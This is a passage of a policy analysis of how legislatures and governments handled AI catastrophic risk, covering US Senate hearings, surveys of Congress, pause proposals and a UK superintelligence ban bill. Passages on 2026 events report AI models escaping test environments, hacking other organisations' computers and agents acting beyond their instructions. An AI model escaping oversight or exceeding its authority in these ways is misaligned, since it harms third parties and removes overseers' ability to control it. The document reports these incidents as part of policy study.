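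Comparisons of the major powers depend heavily on how risks are categorized. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorted every risk named in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies, into a hierarchy with 314 entries at its lowest level. The EU and China each covered 23 of the 45 categories at the next level up. The paper gives the US figure as 20 in one place and 16 in another. It also gives the number of categories common to all three as seven but lists ten, including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decision-making.

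The shared category closest to the safety agenda is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems". In the Chinese rules, it refers to using generative AI in areas such as automated control systems and critical infrastructure. An accident there could be serious, but it need not involve a system with goals of its own. The hierarchy is based largely on companies' lists of forbidden uses and leaves out their policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A hierarchy built this way will contain many kinds of misuse and little misalignment, regardless of governments' views.

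Its most useful result is that only seven of the 23 risk categories in European law came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. The others appeared in non-binding passages such as recitals, where the Act's only reference to alignment with human intent also appears.

A smaller exercise produced a very different ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), an online forum post, scored 21 prominent documents on 29 risks. For each risk, a document got 0 for not mentioning it, 1 for a mention, 2 for provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The mean score was 0.64. Of eight groups of risks, alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

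Misalignment ranks near the top in Franklin's sample and near the bottom in a broad collection of federal documents, and the choice of documents explains much of the difference. Franklin picked documents partly for their prominence and relevance to frontier AI, and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored higher on alignment than the EU AI Act did. The 0.64 average means little, because the scale's steps are uneven and documents lose points for every risk outside their subject. A good treaty on AI weapons, for example, would get a zero for unemployment.

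### Whether catastrophic risk crowded out present harms

*On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023) is a two-sentence statement from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of experts that advises the American president. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's opportunities. A House of Lords committee later made a similar point about distracting policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

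Both committees warned about crowding out, but neither had shown that it had happened. The stronger claim is that policymakers neglected discrimination or privacy because they were busy with extinction. If that were true, catastrophic risk should appear in at least about as many official texts as present harms do.

If misalignment stands for catastrophic risk, the federal collection gives catastrophic risk less attention than discrimination or privacy. Misalignment appears in 38 documents, discrimination in 87 and privacy in 184. The gap is about as wide for substantive measures, which appear in 10 documents for misalignment, 37 for discrimination and 48 for privacy. The real gap is probably wider, since the model is known to over-count and probably does so most for misalignment.

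The result is less clear with a broader count. Dangerous capabilities appear in more documents than discrimination does (123), and 40 of those documents contain measures on them, compared with 37 for discrimination. Someone who worries that biological weapons and cyberattacks have displaced civil rights could fairly cite these numbers. But most people who make the crowding-out argument are objecting to speculation about machines that escape control, which is a different concern from terrorists using chatbots.

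The evidence gives even less support to the committee's second concern, about opportunities. Narayanan and Rathinam found that Congress enacted fewer measures that addressed risks or harms than measures that provided for things like government support and new institutions, and in Africa every strategy stressed development.

These counts do not settle whether existential risk crowded out discrimination, because they cannot show what would have happened otherwise. There might have been 150 documents on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a six-year total cannot rule that out. Figures for each year would help, especially if the number of documents on discrimination had been rising until the spring of 2023 and then stalled. Even then, their share could fall while their number rose. If they went from 20 out of 100 documents a year to 30 out of 200, for example, their share would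 fall from 20% to 15%. A change of president or of the majority in Congress could also affect the figures for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

AGORA excludes civil rights and privacy laws that predate modern AI but still protect people. The table therefore understates how much law exists on present harms. It may also understate how much officials care about those harms, since older laws may have reduced the need for new bills on them but did not cover misalignment.

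Document counts also don't show how much time and money governments spend on an issue. A minister can spend a month on a summit about frontier AI and produce one declaration, while a junior official drafts five notices on privacy. The civil society groups shut out of Bletchley Park complained largely about who got a hearing, which no count of documents can measure.

Other kinds of evidence mostly agree with the counts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) disputed a premise of the "distraction argument", that talk of existential risk leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present harms. They pointed out that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and that Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and jobs. These are only a few favorable examples, and one co-author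 works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. They conceded that work on present harms and work on existential risk can conflict in practice. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people were shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, and reading about catastrophe did not lessen that concern. Because the headlines were randomly assigned, the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than any count of documents. But the result may not apply to legislative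 committees, which have a limited number of hearings and have to choose between topics, whereas a member of the public can worry about both at once.

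## What legislators have said, and how they respond to briefings

Most binding duties and prohibitions need a legislature's approval, so what its members say about AI gives some idea of what a government might adopt next. But one legislator's statement is not government policy, so it does not count on the adoption scale.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six, which included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Three were about general rules for AI, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

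Catastrophic risk came up at the first hearing. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, quoted an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified in July. By then Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away.

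He still dismissed the pause that Bengio and Russell had called for in March. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. This was a prediction, and he gave no reason to think a pause would be unwise. Leach objects that he ruled out a pause even though he knew that a range of experts had called for one.

Leach identifies three ideas that company representatives kept raising and senators repeated. The first, which she sees in this remark, is that nobody can stop AI. The second is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the senators that his tools might one day help cure cancer, but admitted that they could not yet. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies are defending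 the country's values and that heavy regulation would be un-American.

Leach argues that the industry set the terms of the discussion in this way, but her evidence is stronger on how common the ideas were than on where they came from. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, but her appendix lists 21 people, only eight of them purely as industry representatives. Five more have mixed or former ties, including Bengio and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and become a critic of it.

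The timing of Leach's quotations is also a problem. She pairs an Nvidia executive's remark to the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" with a similar line from Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke in May 2023 and the executive in September. She also quotes a start-up founder at length on the dangers of copying China, but Senator Chris Coons had voiced concern about AI that promotes Chinese Communist values eleven months earlier. Senators and executives clearly shared a vocabulary, which the senators could have picked up from earlier lobbying, the press or each other.

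A belief in inevitability did not stop senators from proposing strict rules either. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models. This requirement is close to the sixth of the ten demands, and is hard to reconcile with Leach's claim that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power.

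Her study can't show how much of the 15 hours was spent on loss of control. She looked for ideas about progress and the public interest, did the coding herself and published representative examples instead of counts. One example suggests that optimism about AI and fear of it are compatible. Russell, the witness who valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, had signed the pause letter. Many safety advocates expect enormous benefits from AI, because the systems they worry about controlling would also be capable enough to deliver them.

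### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

On 6 December 2023 the Senate held a forum on catastrophic AI risk, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was the eighth of nine "AI Insight Forums" run by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which consisted of Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three senators from both parties. The group had already arranged three briefings for all senators that summer, one of them classified. Schumer closed both the briefings and the forums to the public, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

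Senator Chuck Schumer's office did publish the participants' written statements. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside participants, including Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent someone. The participants also included the well-known sceptics Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Janet Haven came from Data & Society, a research institute more concerned with harms that AI already causes.

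Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, submitted one of the sceptical statements. Omaar (2023) set out three ways in which a vastly superhuman AI might destroy or permanently cripple humanity: by accident, including through misalignment; through deliberate misuse; or by upsetting a balance such as nuclear deterrence. She compared this fear to people's worry, before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. It did not, and she thought stopping the research would have been wrong.

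The comparison leaves out that physicists were so confident because cosmic rays, some with far more energy than the collider could produce, have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying the planets. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a kind of software that has never existed.

Omaar wrote that senators would have to contend with the risk because they could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan whom to alert if a system passed. Companies would take part voluntarily. The tests would detect AGI only once it existed, which would leave little time to respond if people lost control of the system soon after building it.

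In Schumaker's terms, safety advocates had won access. Senators first wrote specifically on the subject in April 2024, when Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the working group a plan for federal oversight of frontier models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, calls it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme AI risks. The framework names biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, all of which people usually discuss as misuse.

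Legislators took longer to raise loss of control over AI in ordinary committee business. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create a new actor independent of every government. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes both.

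### A survey of every member's statements

Vivid quotations from legislators may be unrepresentative. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, a project that cost about $300, Roe (2026) tried to cover all of Congress. Roe had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, score them. The scores measured how seriously members took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China.

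Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe identified "roughly 20" who took AGI seriously, and the published list has 21 names, about 4% of the members. Sorting them by party and by Roe's notes on their concerns gives this picture:

| | At least somewhat concerned about safety | Mostly or only concerned about China and the AI race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
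| Democrats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Republicans | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 21 |

Members of the two parties are equally likely to think AGI matters, but their reasons differ widely. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the country fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". A count of members who "take AGI seriously" would therefore include several who might vote against anything that slowed American companies.

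The count of 14 legislators in the safety column is generous. It includes Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who talks about dual-use risks, which mostly means misuse. Roe marked another as "maybe" concerned and included Tokuda based on very few statements. Three of the most committed have some technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies.

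Roe admits that the scoring is noisy. A language model asked for a score gives some probability to each of several numbers, and Roe averaged them. If GPT-4o gave a 60% chance to 90 and a 40% chance to 30, the member's score would be

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66

This is steadier than a single answer, but a member with a clearly moderate position could also score 66. Roe checked many of the quotes against their sources, found few errors and thought a sample of the scores reasonable. Some of the 151 may also have spoken about AI in places the search missed.

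A more basic limitation, noted by a commenter on Roe's post who works in politics, is that a politician can express concern about a problem and then oppose every bill that addresses it, because legislation always has some flaw that serves as an excuse. To measure the gap between what politicians say and how they vote, researchers would need votes on the safety agenda, and Congress has held very few. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but a senator could have voted that way to protect children or states' rights without having thought about misalignment.

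State legislatures have voted on AI more often. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study that matched 181 state AI bills to legislators' individual votes. The study ended in 2022, before most of the campaigning on catastrophic risk began.

### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested how legislators respond to different messages by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each message also emphasised either technological competition or ethics, making six versions. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a faulty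 facial recognition match.

Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered or attended. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices sent expert information and 34% higher among those sent stories, and they concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. These increases are relative, so if 50 out of 1,000 control offices had responded, 34% more would be 67.

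Emphasizing ethics worked as well as emphasizing competition. A later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), reported that this held for both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states with less experience of AI legislation. Advocates therefore face a difficult choice, because the legislatures that most need information are often least able to absorb it.

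None of the six versions was about catastrophic risk. A wrongful arrest has an identifiable victim and a police force to blame, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about something that has never happened would hold attention as well. It also measured interest rather than agreement, since a staff member may have clicked on a link to prepare an argument against regulation.

The choice of messages reflected the debate at the time. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies the economic, geopolitical and ethical aspects of AI as especially prominent ways of presenting it to American policymakers. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) combines case studies with a survey to examine how AI became a more partisan issue in state legislatures after at first seeming bipartisan.

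### Briefings on extinction

The best available figures on how legislators respond to briefings about catastrophic risk come from a campaign group, ControlAI, which also published Miotti and Wasil's proposals. Between late 2024 and May 2025, ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, in roughly equal shares from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

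She learned not to open with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because listeners asked how, and she lacked the standing to convince them. Instead she handed them the 2023 extinction statement and let them read the signatures. The statement was one sentence long and asked governments for almost nothing, but she used it when asking them for more.

Some parliamentarians suspected company bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. Others assumed a company's board would stop a dangerous project, or that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme. A few thought governments could not manage AI because they had failed to clean up social media. Even so, one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly. García Martínez trusts that figure more than the compliments she received, because parliamentarians are polite to nearly everyone.

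By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The post's two writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and acknowledge the conflict of interest.

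The rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, so it doesn't measure the meeting's effect. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore it, and some might have signed if asked by email. A proper test would brief randomly chosen legislators and compare them with the rest. Political scientists have run such trials on other subjects in two American state legislatures, using co-sponsorship of bills as one of the outcomes.

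The signatories of the campaign's statement first note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then say themselves that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI systems. Like von der Leyen in 2023, they attribute the warning about extinction to others, but they also call for binding regulation, which she had not linked to extinction.

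lgonza and the co-writer also rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, but this depends on whom they count. The 93 supporters at Westminster are almost equally divided between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons. That is roughly three MPs a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, more than seven a month. It had wealthy backers and a sympathetic press, whereas ControlAI began with no contacts and a subject that few MPs had considered.

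Some supporters also backed legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group of 11 MPs supported an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, much like the eighth demand. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which the Commons had not considered by early May. ControlAI also briefed 100 lawmakers in Canada over about nine months, and it briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff from more than 90 offices.

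### How events changed what lawmakers said in 2026

According to Raw Story, Congress paid little attention to AI after Schumer's closed meetings until Anthropic announced in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful to release publicly. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) described how an OpenAI model had reportedly escaped its test environment, spent days on the internet undetected and attacked another company. Anthropic had taken months to notice three similar incidents. The signatories feared "a much larger catastrophe" and also raised the prospect of mass unemployment. They could now describe loss of control as something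 that had happened on a small scale. None of the 19 was on Roe's January list.

A larger reaction followed a post on X on 8 September by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic after four months. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, then called for urgent action.

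In Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Rozen judged the response broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, because it included lawmakers who seldom spoke forcefully about the subject. Her story describes statements or letters by eight members of Congress, not counting those drafting a bill behind the scenes. Four of the eight had been on Roe's list: Blumenthal, Hawley, Chris Murphy and Nathaniel Moran. The others were Ted Cruz, Patty Murray, Mark Kelly and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

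Their proposals differed greatly. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch". Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI to ask about its agents' behaviour. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, suggested a select committee, and Moran asked for prudence because "we need AI to flourish".

Coxon had warned about AI escaping human control, but Cruz, quoted by Semafor, said the bill he was preparing with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Like the four senators in 2024, he described catastrophe in terms of weapons. A researcher who coded his remark only as a mention of catastrophic risk would miss that he and Coxon were describing different risks.

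It is also unclear how much Coxon had to do with that bill. People familiar with the negotiations said his resignation largely motivated it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Thune was drafting it well before Coxon's post, as he told Reuters in July, so the resignation can at most have sped up the senators' work.

Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Solender found no sign that Johnson planned a wider effort to regulate AI. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. A week after Coxon's post, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not reached agreement and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

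Some members did not believe the warning. "I think he's wrong," a senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, adding that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab by companies they distrusted. British parliamentarians had raised a similar objection with García Martínez. The objection does not fit Coxon well, since he gave up his Anthropic shares to speak out, but it is more reasonable as a response to OpenAI, which was lobbying for national safety rules that it would help shape.

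By November, 42 senators (42%) and 120 representatives (28%) in the incoming Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, according to Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026). By comparison, Roe's January list included 14 members who showed some concern about safety.

The increase is probably real but much smaller than those figures imply. Roe listed people who took AGI seriously, a narrower group than people who have spoken about catastrophic risk. Amram's count includes winners of the November elections as well as sitting members. Amram also had Claude assign the first grades, then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of the representatives'. Scoring the statements from both dates by the same rules would give a fairer comparison.

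## What happened to the proposal for a pause

A pause is the easiest of the ten demands to check, because a government either orders one or doesn't. By December 2026 no national government had ordered companies to stop training advanced AI, for six months or any other period. Calls for a pause continued after the proposal was rejected in 2023, and they have grown into calls to ban superintelligence, usually understood as AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Legislators in London and Washington have put forward bills that would ban it.

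### Answers to the pause letter in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter made headlines on 29 March 2023. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a harsher warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wanted an indefinite halt and predicted that everyone on Earth would die without one. Jean-Pierre laughed at the reporter's delivery and said the administration already had a process for dealing with AI risks. A few days later President Biden said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It could be." Neither backed a pause.

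The Defense Department's chief information officer, John Sherman, was blunter, telling a conference in May that he opposed a six-month pause because "potential adversaries overseas" would not stop. Senator Mike Rounds had made the same argument at an Armed Services subcommittee hearing in April. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, testified at the same hearing that it would be close to impossible to negotiate a verifiable international pause.

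At the first "Oversight of AI" hearing in May, Richard Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker pointed out that there was "no enforcement body to force a pause". Gary Marcus, a witness and cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. If other signatories felt the same way, the letter overstated how many of them expected or even wanted governments to do what it asked.

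Members of the European Parliament were more sympathetic. On 17 April, twelve who were working on the AI Act replied with their own letter. They disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" but agreed with the core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to call a world summit, and promised to include rules for very powerful AI in the Act. The European Commission also continued with the Act. Because the law would take years to apply, Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, proposed a voluntary code of conduct until then.

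Britain's answer was mostly implicit. On the day the letter made headlines, the government published a white paper in which it left AI to existing regulators and warned that rigid new laws could hold back innovation. Officials had written it before the letter appeared, but ministers kept to it. In his October speech Rishi Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand".

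Advocates had replies of varying quality to all of these objections. On competition, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that countries were in a "suicide race", which everyone would lose if anyone's system got out of control. That argument would persuade only people who already thought loss of control was likely. Advocates could more modestly point out that no Chinese company had yet released a model as good as GPT-4, so American companies could stop for six months and probably stay ahead, though with a smaller lead.

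Booker's objection was partly circular, since Congress could have created the enforcement body he said was missing. The letter cited human cloning as a technology the world had restrained, but cloning people had little commercial or military value, whereas governments expected a great deal of both from AI. Matheny's doubt about verification was harder to answer, and the Future of Life Institute tried to answer it with proposals for tracking chips and cloud customers.

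Under the letter's proposal, companies could still have used and improved existing systems, so a pause would have delayed only the benefits of the next generation. The advocates' case was weakest in defining what should be paused. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". A numerical limit came only in October, after the six months had run out, when Miotti and Wasil proposed 10^24 operations.

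None of these responses reaches the lowest level of the adoption scale, because the officials who discussed a pause rejected it, and the other response came from twelve members of a parliament rather than from a government.

### Restrictions that were not a safety pause

On 31 March 2023, two days after the letter made headlines, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority acted over privacy, not in response to the letter. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people about the collection and did not check users' ages. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls. OpenAI remained free to train models of any size throughout, so the episode counts as a temporary prohibition under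 data protection and not as part of the safety agenda.

Keyword searches for "pause" or "moratorium" also turn up proposals to halt AI regulation rather than AI development. In 2025, the "AI moratorium" in American headlines was a proposed ban on state AI laws. That July, European companies asked for a pause that would have delayed the AI Act.

The most recent cases are local. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some of these voters may also have feared AI itself, but rejecting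 a data centre in one town does not limit what a company trains elsewhere.

### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Senator Bernie Sanders later copied its one-sentence demand into a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

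The 2023 pause letter would have stopped the next large training run at every leading laboratory. By 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, so a halt at that level would have banned much of the industry's ordinary work. The new statement would allow that work to continue and prohibit only its most extreme result.

The statement is weaker than the letter in one respect, because a company could go on scaling up its models for years before anyone agreed that it was building superintelligence. Once the prohibition applied, though, it would last until scientists and the public changed their minds, which might never happen. The proposal therefore falls between a pause and a ban. The statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so a government adopting it would have to invent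 a procedure.

### The British bill

ControlAI, a campaign group, took the idea to the British parliamentarians its staff had been briefing. It had first made a milder request for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that the number of lawmakers supporting that request passed 100 in December 2025. One of them was Viscount Camrose, who was the AI minister in 2023 when the government chose not to legislate.

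The Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office, and blamed "competing priorities". Sobel also backed the emergency shutdown amendment of March 2026, which would not itself halt anything. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

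On 7 September the minister for AI issued a written statement about AI agents that had acted beyond their instructions over the summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). Such agents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement. Narayan wrote that people's ability to control these systems must advance along with the systems' capabilities, but he also wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". The statement counts as a mention of loss of control, but that aim is hard to reconcile with a halt.

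Sobel introduced his bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial ..." (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

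The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, avoids comparing machines with human intelligence. It defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This describes the danger well, but nobody can safely test for it by building the system and watching. Most of the practical work therefore falls to three kinds of "precursor":

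- Resources are the inputs needed to build such a system. Ministers would have to include computing power and could require its suppliers to keep a register of customers.
- Skills are dangerous things a model can do without meaningful human direction, including breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons. Ministers would prescribe precautions to stop developers from materially improving them.
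- Accelerants are research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The draft names one, automated AI research, and makes it a crime to pursue it intentionally.

The draft contains no compute threshold, but it would affect existing companies quickly. Deliberately making a model better at breaking into computers on its own would count as facilitating superintelligence, even if the model were far from superintelligent. Narayan reported that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, so the provision would interfere with a trend already under way. OpenAI had also publicly announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher. A company could not defend itself by proving that it had meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code.

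An individual convicted of developing or operating superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed. The draft also commits Britain to seeking an international agreement, without which a company could move the work abroad.

In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but left open narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Stan reports that the government still held that the bill was not the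 right approach.

On 14 September, the parliamentary human rights committee that Sobel chairs called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) quotes him as wanting "proportionate" regulation that would protect people affected by automated decisions. The committee's call gave ministers who found a ban too drastic a more conventional proposal from the same MP, but they had trouble settling on any approach. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

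*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that few bills of this kind become law without the government's help, because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons had scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. That debate almost certainly did not take place. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first in the Commons on the subject.

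The campaign had gained access to Parliament and a short hearing for its bill. The proposed ban had not reached any level on the adoption scale, and "exploring" narrower security measures is too vague to count as a commitment to them.

### Two bills in the US Congress

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first tried to slow AI by stopping construction. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a proposed moratorium on AI data centres, which they called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would bar companies from building or upgrading these centres until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers and kept electricity bills from rising. One of those laws would also have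 to expressly end the moratorium.

Unlike the local ballot measures, this bill has a clear connection to the pause campaign. In the bill's findings, Sanders quoted the 2023 letter at length, along with Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. The bill would have restricted the growth of computing power, but companies could have kept training more powerful models in the data centres they already had. It therefore meets neither the ninth demand, for a pause on training, nor the tenth, for a permanent cap.

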